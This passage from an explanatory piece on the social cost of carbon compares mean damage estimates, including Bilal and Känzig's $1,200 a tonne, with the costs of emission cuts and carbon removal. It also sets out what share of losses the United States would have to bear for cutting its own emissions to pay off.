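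A government that wants to do the most good on average should go by the mean harm. The reweighted mean is about $360 in today's money, more than four times the $80 that an average measure costs. That $80 is also below the mean of the published estimates, the experts' best estimate and Bilal and Känzig's figure from local temperatures. Of the main central figures, only the published median of $39 is lower. The case for spending $80 is therefore fairly strong, even though the low end of the range is below $80. The case for paying $300 to capture CO2 from the air is much weaker, because the reweighted mean is above $300 but the unweighted mean is below it.

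Bilal and Känzig's estimate of $1,200 a tonne is above the top of Moore and colleagues' range, which covers only studies published up to 2020. If Bilal and Känzig are right, all but the most expensive carbon removal would be worthwhile. However, the social cost of carbon does not affect how measures rank against each other, so one that costs $80 a tonne is always better than one that costs $300.

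The answer also depends on whose losses a government counts. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $149 of damage worldwide, a measure costing $80 a tonne would pay for itself within the United States only if Americans suffered at least 54% of the losses, which is far more than their share of the world economy. If the damage is $1,200, they would need to suffer only 7%. Bilal and Känzig therefore conclude that the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did the same, whereas under conventional estimates it would not.
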